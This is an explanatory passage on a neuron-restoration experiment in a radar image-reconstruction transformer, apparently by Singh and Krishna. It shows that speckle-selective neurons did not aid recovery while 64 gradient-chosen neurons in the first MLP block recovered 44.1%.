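$$R=\frac{r_{\text{restored}}-r_{\text{noisy}}}{r_{\text{clean}}-r_{\text{noisy}}}$$

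If speckle lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5 and the replacement raises it to 0.62, the recovery is 40%.

The model has 38 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, and 36 of them still do so when most of the picture is hidden. Restoring these 36 made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%. Restoring a different set of 64 neurons in the first MLP block recovered 44.1%. Singh and Krishna chose these 64 by multiplying the change speckle caused in each activation by the gradient of the score, which estimates how much correcting that activation would help. They chose the neurons using one set of scenes and measured the recovery on another.

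Singh and Krishna also gave the 64 neurons clean activations from a different scene. This made the reconstruction worse, with a recovery of −20.2%, so the neurons hold information about the particular scene and don't just signal that the picture is clean. In a second test, they restored the 64 neurons while holding the 36 speckle neurons at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained.

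"Responds to speckle" is therefore a good description of the 36 neurons, but it would have led an engineer to the wrong neurons. People chose this description and designed the test for it, so the result doesn't measure the accuracy of automatic labels. The location of the useful neurons also depends on the model and the task. In a similar transformer trained on ImageNet, restoration worked best in the third MLP block. When the radar model classified land cover instead of reconstructing pictures, restoring the 64 neurons brought no clear gain, and only restoring the whole first MLP block did.
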